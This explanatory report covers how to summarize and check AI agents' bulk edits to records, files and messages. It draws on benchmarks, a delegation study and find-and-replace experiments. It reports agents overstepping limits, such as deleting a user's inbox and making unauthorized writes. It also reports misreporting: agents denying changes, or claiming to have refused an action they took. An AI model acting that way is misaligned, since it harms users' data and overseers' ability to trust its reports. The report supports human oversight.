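# Summarizing bulk edits across hundreds of records, files or messages

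## One wrong change among thousands

In a bulk edit, or batch, software changes many separate records, files or messages under one instruction. A find-and-replace across a long document is a small bulk edit. Larger ones include a mail filter that relabels ten years of messages and a spreadsheet import that overwrites a column in a customer database. *Get Started with Field Audit Trail*, a training page from Salesforce, which sells such databases, treats bulk uploads that modify thousands of fields at once as routine.

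An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools. When a user gives it an instruction in plain English, the agent, rather than the user, decides which records to change and how to change each one. Afterwards, the user wants to know whether the agent did what the instruction asked for and nothing else. A user can check ten records one by one, but almost nobody will check thousands, so they have to rely on a summary. That summary can describe the batch accurately overall and still not show one wrong edit.

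People notice large failures. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Yue said it deleted the entire inbox. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Yue had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks, and had to run to the computer to stop the agent. If the agent had instead mislabeled one email, Yue might never have known.

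### What an edit list holds

An edit list is the complete machine-made record of a batch. Each line gives the item, the field, the old value and the new value. Software can log every write as it happens, or it can copy the database before the job and again afterwards and compare the copies. *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark for agents that work in business applications such as Slack and Box, uses copies. If T_before and T_after are the two copies of a table, *Agent-Diff* (2026) computes:

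- Inserts = T_after ∖ T_before
- Deletes = T_before ∖ T_after
- Updates = {(e, e′) : e.pk = e′.pk and e ≠ e′}

The backslash means "in the first but not in the second", and pk is the primary key, which identifies a single record. When a batch only alters existing records, only the updates matter. An update is a pair of old and new versions with the same key and at least one different value. Comparing the two versions column by column gives the lines of the edit list.

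A stray edit is a change in the batch that the user did not ask for or would not have wanted. A missed edit is an item that should have changed but did not. A complete edit list includes every stray edit but no missed edits, because it leaves out items whose old and new versions are the same.

Logs are less reliable than copies in one respect, because someone has to choose what they cover. The standard change log in Salesforce tracks 20 fields per object (a type of record, such as contacts), and the extended version tracks up to 200. If an agent changes a field that wasn't selected, the log doesn't record it.

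The agent's own report of its work can't replace an edit list. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested small open-weight models as agents on nine database systems. One task was a bulk edit to raise order totals by 10%, but only for customers from Turkey. They scored every trial by comparing the database before and after, without relying on the agent's account. At least one in five of the trials with damage ended without a usable report, usually because the agent ran out of turns. When agents did report, they overlooked or denied the change in at least 4% of their reports.

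Most of those models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current models. Other studies also found misreporting. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on simulated business systems. One model family made a change that needed a board's approval while reporting that it had refused to. A grader who read only the transcript would have scored those runs as safe refusals. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of coding agents that harmed or exposed their users' files. Where the agent's reaction was recorded, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. In that collection, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% noticed later, but the true share of late discoveries is probably higher because people can't report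 damage they haven't found.

A user still needs the edit list after testing the agent and restricting its permissions. In Khurdi's development set, the combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage caused none in 80% of single trial runs. Yue's weeks with the test inbox fit that pattern. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task called for. Kaya and colleagues tested permissions without using a model, by running scripted mistakes on the databases. The vendors' recommended minimal permissions stopped none of the six mass updates, because an account allowed to update a table can also update it wrongly.

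### An invented batch of 4,000 edits

The batch that follows is invented, and so are its errors. It gives every kind of summary the same material to work on.

A customer database holds 10,000 contacts. The user's instruction is to set the field Region to "EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) for every contact in a listed European, Middle Eastern or African country, and to change nothing else. The agent edits 4,000 contacts. Their old Region was Europe for 2,600 of them, Middle East for 800 and Africa for 600. Of the 6,000 contacts that the agent left alone, 5,999 needed no change. Five contacts went wrong:

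| Error | The contact | Lines in the edit list | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Region was Europe, and should have become EMEA | Region: Europe → APAC | Stray edit: right record, wrong new value |
| B | In Brazil, but with Europe as its old Region | Region: Europe → EMEA | Stray edit: a record outside the instruction |
| C | Region was Africa | Region: Africa → EMEA; Email: old address → different address | Stray edit: an extra change in a second field |
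| D | In Kenya, and Region is still Africa | None | Missed edit |
| E | In Atlanta, with a +1 phone number; Country is "Georgia" and the old Region was Europe | Region: Europe → EMEA | Stray edit: fits the wording of the instruction, not its purpose |

Error A is a plain slip, one "APAC" (Asia-Pacific) where "EMEA" belonged.

Error B looks like the result of picking contacts by their old Region when the instruction was about countries. Somebody had misfiled the Brazilian contact long before, and the agent relied on that mistake. The contact's line in the edit list differs from 2,597 correct ones only in its identifier. The list has no column for country, so even a careful reader would have to open the contact to see the problem.

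With error C the requested change is correct, and a check that looks only for the requested change will pass it. Benchmarks have had this gap too. The automatic checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested state exists at the end of a task, so an agent that gets there and also writes to something unrelated still scores a success; the study had to look for such extra writes separately. A stricter test, in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), compares the final database in each of 507 business tasks with a correct end state prepared in advance, field by field, and so detects duplicates and changes to unrelated records. It would catch error C, but the user of a real batch has no prepared answer to compare with. (Anyone who had one could simply load it and skip the agent.)

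Error D leaves nothing behind in the edit list. To find the Kenyan contact, someone has to search the records that did not change.

Error E is the nastiest of the five, I would have thought, for any automatic check.

The country list includes Georgia, the country in the Caucasus, but the "Georgia" in this contact's Country field refers to the American state. The contact would still pass an automated test based on the instruction. Only the city and phone number indicate the mistake, and the instruction doesn't include either.

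The DELEGATE-52 test measured how often language models make errors when they edit in bulk, but the figure of five errors in one batch is just a convenient number.

### Why neither the total nor the full list is enough

When the job ends, the agent accurately reports "4,000 contacts updated". The total includes contacts A, B, C and E, and would be the same whether their new values were right or wrong. C is counted once, although two of its fields changed, and D is not counted.

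Knowing how many contacts to expect would not help a user notice the errors. The instruction called for a new Region on 4,000 contacts, and the agent edited 4,000. The totals match because the agent wrongly edited one contact, the Brazilian one, and missed another, the Kenyan one.

The full edit list, by contrast, is too long to check reliably. Its 4,001 lines show 4,000 changes of Region and one altered email address. At three seconds a line, reading it takes three hours and twenty minutes. Even someone willing to spend the afternoon on it could easily miss the altered address, because people are bad at looking for something that is almost never there.

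People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and know it best from baggage screening and radiology. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which making targets rare raised the share missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. In their own analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, observers could tell a target from its surroundings about as well when targets were rare, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

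These studies are only loosely comparable to checking an edit list. Observers searched images, and most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, whereas only 0.1% of the edited contacts (four of 4,000) are wrong. The effect grew as targets became rarer, which would make the batch harder to check. But it was weaker when observers weren't told after each trial whether they had been right, and someone reading an edit list doesn't get that feedback either.

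Boredom seems to account for much of people's tendency to miss rare items. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays and asked them at intervals whether they were thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the extra misses when the T was rare, among the 60 participants whose data they kept.

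Studies of data entry are closer to the task of reading rows. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, assigned 195 students to type in data sheets and either check their entries by eye, type everything twice so that mismatches would show, or not check at all. Checking by eye left about thirty times as many errors as typing twice, and was not significantly better than not checking. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, then planted errors for 412 students to find, and double entry again did best. However, the students sometimes made the two entries match each other but not the original sheet. A comparison finds only mismatches, so it would miss error E, where the Country field matches the country list.

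Repetition may also wear reviewers down. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general danger as oversight saturation, in which agents produce more than people can examine and approval becomes a reflex well before anything visibly fails.

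### Five kinds of summary

Five kinds of summary, in use or under study, keep some of the detail that a one-line total omits and are shorter than a 4,001-line list.

- Groups: software puts edits that share chosen features, such as the same old and new value, under one heading, so that the user reads a few headings and opens the ones that look odd.
- Before-and-after counts: a table gives the number of records for each pair of old and new value in a field.
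- Rules with exceptions: one sentence, such as "every contact with Region Europe now has EMEA", covers thousands of edits, and a short list names the records that break it.
- Outlier flags: software marks the edits whose features differ from those of most others in the batch, and the user looks at those.
- Samples: the user checks a random selection of edits closely and estimates from it how many of the rest are wrong.

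## How language models go wrong when they edit: the DELEGATE-52 test

Which summary a user needs depends on how agents go wrong. Almost any summary will show that an agent has wrecked hundreds of records at once, but one wrong value in a thousand is much harder to show. DELEGATE-52 is a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives repeated edits by a language model. Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research published it in April 2026, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. The models rewrite whole documents, so the benchmark is only an indirect guide to bulk edits, but it has detailed data on how large the errors are and when they happen.

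### The round trip

Grading an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and preparing thousands of those is expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that a second instruction can undo. In one task, the model has to split the accounting ledger of a nonprofit, Hack Club, into a separate file for each category of expense. A fresh session of the same model then has to merge those files back into one ledger in date order. If both steps go perfectly, the result matches the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

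The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

where s is the original document, ŝ_{k/2} is the version that comes back after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1 (the results below multiply it by 100). Each run chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and each trip started from whatever the one before had left.

The 52 domains include accounting, recipes, crystallography, music notation and Python code. The test uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unneeded material. For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that breaks documents into their parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps 40% and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it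 a lot. A score of 75 therefore means a weighted loss of a quarter, which isn't the same as losing a quarter of the words.

A round trip can overstate how well a model edits, because an edit that the model only partly carries out is easier to undo. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify a sample of the steps, and it marked about 17% as partial.

### What survived

The test covered 19 models, which lost 50% on average over 20 interactions. The three strongest lost about 25%. The table gives their results and those of GPT 4o, an older model. A severe failure here is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

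| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a severe failure by interaction 2 | By interaction 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% |

Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping Python files essentially intact to the end. Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reports an average loss in Python of below 1%. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a domain if it still scored 98 or more after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of the 52 domains.

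For a single bulk instruction to an agent, the scores after two interactions are more relevant than those after twenty. Even those probably overstate the danger for a job like the 4,000 contacts. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to type out the edited files in full, which put even lines unrelated to the instruction at risk, whereas updating a Region field leaves the rest of the record alone. The researchers also excluded tasks that a short program could finish, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and many bulk edits are tasks of this kind.

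Much of the damage came from varying the edits. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of about 87 after repeating one edit and its inverse ten times, compared with 67 after making different edits to the same documents. This is mildly encouraging for bulk edits, which apply one instruction throughout, though repeating an edit on one document is not the same as applying it to thousands of different records.

A separate experiment tested GPT 5.4 on documents from five domains, cut to six lengths. The model scored lower at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000, and the gap grew with repeated editing. After a single round trip, it scored 97.3 at 1,000 tokens and 90.1 at 10,000. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. An edit list of 4,001 lines runs well past 10,000 tokens, so a model that had to retype the whole table would be working far outside the range of this test.

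The four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools did slightly worse with them than without, by 6 points on average and 3 for GPT 5.4, even though an agent that can run code doesn't need to retype anything. The setup was basic, and Microsoft warns against treating it as representative of production systems, many of which add checking steps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, apparently without published DELEGATE-52 scores. These may well do better, since the improvement from GPT 4o to GPT 5.4 took only 16 months.

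### Severe failures and small ones

Averaged over hundreds of runs, scores fell smoothly, but in single runs a document would come back nearly intact several times and then its score would drop by 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip. These severe failures accounted for at least four-fifths of every model's total loss. Stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but they had severe failures later and in fewer runs. Seeing an agent do a job well five times is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that the sixth will go well.

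These results don't show how often a model gets a single value wrong. One wrong amount in a ledger of 200 entries would lower the score by a fraction of a point. Such errors are counted with other minor damage in the remaining fifth or less of the loss.

The researchers also separated deletion from corruption, in the 38 domains where counting elements such as ledger entries or ingredients makes sense. If n_ref is the number of elements in the original and n_gen the number that came back, then

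- coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1)
- deletion = 1 − coverage
- corruption = coverage − score

Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rest was corruption, meaning content that was still there but wrong. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the formula also treats that as corruption, because the number of entries stays the same. So a larger share of the damage from better models can't be found by counting entries.

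In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, the kind of error that a count does reveal. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, a column for *Fortune*, reports that Yue had told the agent to "Confirm before acting". The instruction had worked on the test inbox, but the real one was too large, and Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the likely cause, context compaction. When a long session reaches the limit of how much text a model can take in at once, the software compresses the earlier part, and an instruction can get lost.

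Counting the messages before and after the edit would have caught the loss immediately, but it would have missed a message under the wrong label, because mislabeling doesn't change the total.

### Asking a model to check the batch

Laban and colleagues have some discouraging evidence about using another model to check 4,000 edits when that is too many for people to read. They were testing whether an off-the-shelf measure could replace their 52 scoring programs. They took 9,851 pairs of original and returned documents and scored each pair again with generic methods, including character-by-character comparison, measures of similar meaning, and GPT 5.4 as a judge that rated equivalence from 0 to 100.

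GPT 5.4 was the best judge. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the detailed scores, where 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order. But many of those pairs were easy to judge because the returned document was far too short or too long. Among pairs whose lengths were within 20% of each other, the correlation fell to 0.47, so its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Model judges also tended to be too generous, giving high marks to documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

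A bulk edit is like the hard pairs, since changing "Europe" to "EMEA" barely alters the length of the text. It would be unwise to give a model the old and new tables and trust its judgment that nothing is wrong. The experiment doesn't rule out narrower uses, though, because the judge gave one overall rating to a whole document. Checking records one at a time, with a precise question about each, is an easier job that the experiment didn't test.

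*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) found that the position of the relevant rows in a table can also affect whether models discover errors. The test moved those rows but kept their contents and the question the same. A checker going through a long edit list might miss an error in one position and catch it in another.

Nor does it help much to ask the same model several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, which rated each item ten times. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, then N ratings carry as much information as

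N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the part of their data with about as many right answers as wrong ones, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. But a model that takes the American Georgia for the country once will probably do so on the next nine tries.

Checking with two different methods works better than using one method twice. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared a fixed rule with a language model at spotting wrong brand names in 500 Amazon listings. Only the rule was wrong on 146 listings, only the model on 39, and both on 43. Someone who read just the 185 listings where the two disagreed would find most of the errors but miss the 43 that both got wrong. At that rate of disagreement, they would have to read nearly 1,500 rows in a batch of 4,000.

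### One script or thousands of decisions

An agent can carry out a bulk edit by writing one script and running it on every record, or by reading each record and deciding separately. The two methods produce different patterns of mistakes, which matters for any summary.

A script applies the same logic everywhere, so a flaw in it affects every record that triggers it. *From Interpretation to Compilation* (Dong and Wang, 2026) includes a sample script that a model might write to select beginners' courses in machine learning. The script looks for the letters "ML" anywhere in a course's title or subject, so it would also accept every beginners' course with "HTML" in the title. Running it again would produce the same list.

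Scripts can also miss whole blocks of records. One task in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) required code to convert the files in a folder to another format. Every model's code processed only the top level, so it would have missed every file in the subfolders. *PBE Meets LLM* (2025) describes a model that had to infer a transformation from examples. The second value happened to go up by one with each row, and the model mistook it for a row number. Its code worked on the examples but crashed on data without that pattern, an error that is at least easy to notice.

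A model that decides record by record can get 3,999 contacts right and one wrong, as in error A, because the decisions don't all depend on one shared line of code. But such mistakes aren't purely random. Zhang and Martinez's correlations mean that they are tied to particular items, presumably the confusing ones, so if many items in a batch are confusing in the same way, the model may get many of them wrong. Some systems save money by putting several records into one request, and *SEMA-SQL* (2026) found that this increased errors in one such system, BlendSQL.

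Dong and Wang measured how often a generated script gives the same result as a separate request for each row. Using GPT-5 mini, they ran 100 filtering tasks and 100 tasks that assign each row a new value, both ways. The results matched on about 91% of rows in each set. On a batch of 4,000, a 9% mismatch would be 360 records. The study used the row-by-row answers as its reference for these tasks, so the figure doesn't show which approach was right when they differed. It also doesn't show how the errors were spread.

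Repeated mistakes are easier for a reviewer to find and fix. A flaw that affects 300 records will probably turn up in any handful of them, and correcting the script fixes them all. A reviewer who finds one scattered mistake learns little about where the next one is. Whether a mistake repeats depends on the data as well as the agent. A faulty script makes only one error if only one record has the feature that triggers it, and error E could have arisen that way. Agents also mix scripted and direct editing. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4 with tools ran code for 45% of its edits and wrote files out directly for about half.

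### Checking for changes nobody requested

DELEGATE-52 measures damage to documents. Benchmarks that run agents in business software are a closer match for bulk edits, because they can check the database afterwards for changes that weren't part of the task.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the writes that the user had authorized, and counted as collateral damage

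CD = W ∖ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

that is, every write in the agent's record W that neither the request nor routine bookkeeping permits. Such writes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal.

Ambiguous requests account for much of that. One task asked for Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to go to a colleague when two emails matched, and taking any action before asking which email to send counted as a violation. On tasks without such ambiguity, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized write. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. These are rates per task, so multiplying them by 4,000 would not predict the number of stray edits in a batch of that size.

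Even automated checks built for this purpose can miss unwanted changes. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, tests the changes that an agent makes to the apps' databases. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs, added one unwanted change to each, and checked whether they still passed the benchmarks' tests. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers after a dinner. A run that sent one request twice still passed, because the tests matched each new request to the coworker who should get it but didn't count the requests. Adding a count fixed the problem.

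Abrich found a similar gap in WorkArena, which has agents fill in forms in a browser. When the check ran only once, after the agent had submitted the form, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. In both benchmarks, the tests caught every wrong value and omission that Abrich had confirmed as an error. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the tests' code, so they show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make errors that the tests miss. But agents do repeat writes. In AppWorld's baseline data, 29 failed runs sent the same payment request twice.

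Some errors are invisible even to someone who opens the record. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a case in which the agent reported success and everything a user could see looked right, but a stored field had the wrong type (as when software saves a number as text). Only a check that compared types as well as values in the final database caught the error.

*Agent-Diff* has the strictest rule of these benchmarks. Every insertion, deletion and update must match a change the task calls for, or involve only fields the test explicitly ignores, such as timestamps. Any other change fails the run. This rule requires a full description of the permitted changes, which the benchmark's developers prepared in advance. Even without one, checking that only the Region field changed would be enough to find the altered email address in error C.

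## Grouping similar edits: the clustered find-and-replace experiment

Find-and-replace is the bulk edit that most computer users know best. Text editors usually let the user either confirm each match or replace them all at once. In *Cluster-Based Find and Replace*, Miller and Marshall (2004) tested a program that groups similar matches so that the user can replace a whole group with a single decision. They expected people to work faster and more accurately with it.

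### Confirming each match or replacing them all

Confirming each match is slow, and the tedium causes its own errors. When nearly every answer is Yes, bored or impatient users start pressing Yes without looking, so the confirmation no longer prevents wrong replacements. The rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found among reviewers of agents' code may come from a similar habit.

A user who replaces everything at once has to trust the search pattern. A search for "labor" also finds "elaborate" and "laboratory". Miller and Marshall collected published examples of what seem to be find-and-replace accidents, including "eLabourated" in a *Wall Street Journal* article that also mentioned the British Labour Party. A Danish guide to Windows contained the word "stogard", apparently because a translator had replaced "and" with the Danish "og" inside "standard". A more precise pattern would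 avoid such accidents, but the user has to guess which false matches the document contains in order to write one.

People who use agents can face the same choice. Affinity's *Review and approve agent suggestions* describes a customer-record system that saves an agent's suggestions to the database only after the user clicks Accept or Accept All. With 4,000 suggestions, using Accept means thousands of clicks, and using Accept All means trusting the agent as completely as someone who clicks Replace All trusts the search pattern.

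### How the program forms groups

Miller and Marshall built their program into LAPIS, an experimental text editor. The program describes each match by a list of binary features, which are yes-or-no statements about the matched text or its surroundings. Some features combine one of seven relations, such as "just before", "in" or "containing", with a pattern that LAPIS already recognizes. "Just before Number" is true if a number immediately follows the match, and "in Comment" is true if the match is inside a comment in Java code. Other features use strings from the matches, such as "starts with http://", and the program keeps each of these only if it holds for at least half of the matches.

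The program then drops any feature that is true of every match, since it can't tell them apart. If f₁, …, f_k are the features that remain, two matches m and m′ go into the same group when

f_i(m) = f_i(m′) for every i from 1 to k

Two matches that differ in even one feature go into different groups. With k features there can be up to 2^k groups (1,024 for ten features), but never more groups than matches.

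Miller and Marshall wanted each group to be uniform, meaning that the user should replace either all of its matches or none. They also wanted groups to be large, so that the user would have fewer decisions to make. These aims conflict because adding a feature can split a group but never merge two. With too many features, every match ends up in its own group and the user must confirm each one separately. If there are too few, a group can mix matches that should change with matches that shouldn't, and replacing all of them causes errors.

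They chose the strict matching rule because it tends to produce small, uniform groups. More sophisticated methods such as k-means, which requires setting the number of groups in advance, are more likely to mix right and wrong matches. They could also have weighted features differently so that minor differences would not split a group.

Even the strict rule can produce a mixed group. Marshall's 2003 master's thesis, *Cluster-Based Find and Replace*, which has the same title as the later paper, gives the example of a paragraph in which a copying fault has turned every quotation mark and apostrophe into a question mark. Only one of the paragraph's 11 question marks is genuine. The program sorts them into four groups and puts the genuine one with those that should become double quotation marks, so replacing that whole group at once would introduce an error. Marshall blamed the shortness of the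 text and expected the program to separate the genuine question mark from the others in a longer document.

### The experiment

Miller and Marshall recruited 16 people around a university campus, most of them students and all of them familiar with find-and-replace. Everyone did four tasks, two with the grouped interface and two with an ordinary one modeled on Microsoft Word and Notepad. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and the assignment of interfaces.

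- Calendar: in an exam timetable, change "M" to "Monday", but only in exam dates and not in, say, an instructor's initials.
- Quotation marks: restore the apostrophes and double quotation marks that had turned into question marks.
- Figure: remove the asterisk from "figure*" in a marked-up document, except in the commands that begin and end a figure.
- Labor: change every form of "labor" to the British spelling without altering "elaborate" or "laboratory".

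Participants announced when they thought they had finished. The researchers compared the result with a correct version and, if it was wrong, told the participant that it contained errors but not how many or where. The participant then kept working until it was correct. The times below include the time spent on corrections. The error rates are the share of participants whose first result contained at least one error.

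| Task | Matches | Groups | Median time, ordinary | Median time, grouped | Errors in first result, ordinary | Errors in first result, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 97 | 11 | 8:29 | 2:58 | 71% | 13% |
| Quotation marks | 35 | 22 | 4:27 | 10:05 | 25% | 38% |
| Figure | 55 | 25 | 4:43 | 3:29 | 50% | 38% |
| Labor | 54 | 44 | 4:57 | 5:21 | 63% | 63% |

Only three of the differences were statistically significant. With grouping, people were faster and more accurate on the calendar task, and slower on the quotation marks task. Miller and Marshall concluded that grouping may improve speed on some tasks but not accuracy.

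Each figure in the table comes from seven or eight people, so the drop from 71% to 13% on the calendar task is a drop from five people in seven to one in eight. It would probably have looked larger if the researchers had included the one participant who ran out of time, who was doing the calendar task with the ordinary interface. In the other three tasks combined, 11 of 24 first results contained errors with the ordinary interface, and the same number did with the grouped one.

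The calendar suited the method unusually well. The best ordinary search, for a capital M standing alone as a word, found 97 matches, and 73 of them had to change. The program sorted the 97 into 11 groups, and the 73 filled four of them. The calendar was also laid out as a table with every correct replacement in the same column, which gave participants a visual cue. In the labor task, by contrast, the program hardly grouped the matches at all, sorting 54 of them into 44 groups.

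The quotation marks took longer because participants couldn't see enough of the text. The panel showed only a few words on either side of each match, but deciding what to do with the two question marks in "courses??" requires reading the whole sentence. Participants had to find the match in the document, which was difficult because every selected match was highlighted in the same color. Most scanned the document by eye, and one switched a match on and off to make it blink.

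So the result doesn't show that grouping itself slowed people down. Better highlighting might have removed much of the delay. But someone checking a batch of database edits has a similar problem if the summary shows only the changed field of each record.

The grouped interface also differed from the ordinary one by displaying all the matches together. In an earlier study described in the thesis, with 13 people and three tasks, Marshall tried to separate this effect from that of grouping by adding a third interface, a plain list of all the matches in document order. The plain list produced the most error-free documents and the lowest average number of errors, 9.8 per document, against 44 with groups and 60 with the ordinary interface. This is weak evidence that the list is better, because the differences in errors were not statistically significant and a few disastrous runs on the calendar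 dominated the averages. But it is a reason to doubt that grouping is always what helps when a grouped display does well.

### How people used the groups

Before the experiment, Miller and Marshall tested four rounds of prototypes, partly on paper. They had expected people to pick a group, replace it and move on to the next. Nearly everyone instead tried to select every correct match before pressing Replace once. An early version let people replace a group only as a unit, which frustrated these testers when a group contained both correct and incorrect matches. Nobody used the button for setting a group aside, whatever its label, and some thought it might delete the text from the document.

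The researchers also had trouble telling people what a group contained. Their first prototypes listed the features that a group's members shared, such as "just before Punctuation" and "not just after Tag". Testers found these lists unreadable and couldn't use them to decide whether to replace the group. A heading that gave only the number of matches was no better. People did best when they could see the matches themselves, each with some surrounding text.

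When the program displayed groups closed, with one match as an example, users opened every group to check for matches that differed. When it displayed them open, several users clicked on the matches one by one, as if the list had no groups. Marshall suggested that the main benefit might come from sorting the matches. In a sorted list, a person can accept a long run of similar matches and then skip a long run of others, and is less likely to accept a wrong one out of habit.

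None of the roughly 40 people who tried versions of the interface asked to choose the features, although many wanted a better explanation of the groups. They could open everything because the tasks were small. A user is unlikely to read all of a group of 2,599 contacts, so in a large batch they have to rely on the heading.

### The invented batch in five groups

Headings are easier to write for a database than for prose. Suppose software groups the 4,000 contacts by which fields changed, the old Region and the new Region. (Each of these amounts to several yes-or-no features, such as "the old Region was Europe".)

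| Fields changed | Old Region → new Region | Contacts | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Europe → EMEA | 2,599 | B and E |
| Region | Middle East → EMEA | 800 | None |
| Region | Africa → EMEA | 599 | None |
| Region and Email | Africa → EMEA | 1 | C |
| Region | Europe → APAC | 1 | A |

The user would see the first three columns, and the third makes the two odd contacts easy to spot. Errors A and C each form a group of one. Both were easy to miss in an edit list of 4,001 lines, but a user reading five headings would probably notice "Europe → APAC" and would have reason to ask why one contact's email address had changed.

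Errors B and E remain in the largest group. They match its 2,597 correct edits on all three chosen features, so the group looks uniform when it isn't. Opening the group wouldn't help much, because the user would see the same change 2,599 times.

Adding the country as a feature would separate the Brazilian contact, and "Brazil: Europe → EMEA" would be a very helpful heading. But it might also produce a hundred or more headings, and every country with a single customer would form a group of one. The Atlanta contact would still be grouped with the contacts from the Caucasus, because its Country field also contains "Georgia". The phone prefix would separate it, but someone would have to think of including it before knowing about the error.

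This batch is an easy case for grouping because it has only one correct new value. If the job were to raise every order total by 10%, almost every order would have its own pair of old and new totals, and grouping by exact values would produce nearly as many groups as orders. Grouping by a broader feature, such as "the total went up", would put all the orders in one group, including any whose total had doubled by mistake.

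Error D, the Kenyan contact that the agent missed, is in none of the five groups. Miller and Marshall's program has the same limitation. It groups only the text that the search pattern found, so a word that the pattern missed, perhaps because of a spelling mistake, never appears. They suggested searching more loosely to find such cases, though this would produce many more matches to examine. The equivalent here would be to group the 6,000 unedited contacts as well, by country and current Region. The missed contact would then appear under "Kenya: Africa", in another long list of headings.

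### Grouping edits in code review

Programmers have since used groups to review changes to software. ClusterChanges, a tool that Barnett, Bird and colleagues of Microsoft presented in *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015), takes the stretches of code that changed and puts two of them together if any of these conditions holds:

- Both are in the same method, which is a named block of code.
- One changes the definition of something, such as a method, and the other changes a place that uses it.
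- Both change places that use the same thing, and its definition is in the set of submitted files but hasn't itself changed.

If the first stretch belongs with the second and the second with the third, the tool then puts all three in one group, even if the first and third have nothing directly in common. This differs from Miller and Marshall's idea because two changes can belong together even if they look nothing alike.

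The Microsoft researchers ran the tool on 1,000 sets of changes to Office 2013. Nearly 42% of the sets contained more than one substantial group and could potentially be split for review. Sixteen of 20 developers said the tool had divided their own changes correctly and completely. These developers already knew the purpose of each change, but a reviewer of an agent's work may not.

The tool has a weakness with bulk edits, which it can scatter across many groups. The researchers found that sets with many groups often contained one simple change repeated across many methods, such as a renamed variable or an added log message. The tool separated these changes because they had no definition-and-use link. Grouping by similarity would have kept them together.

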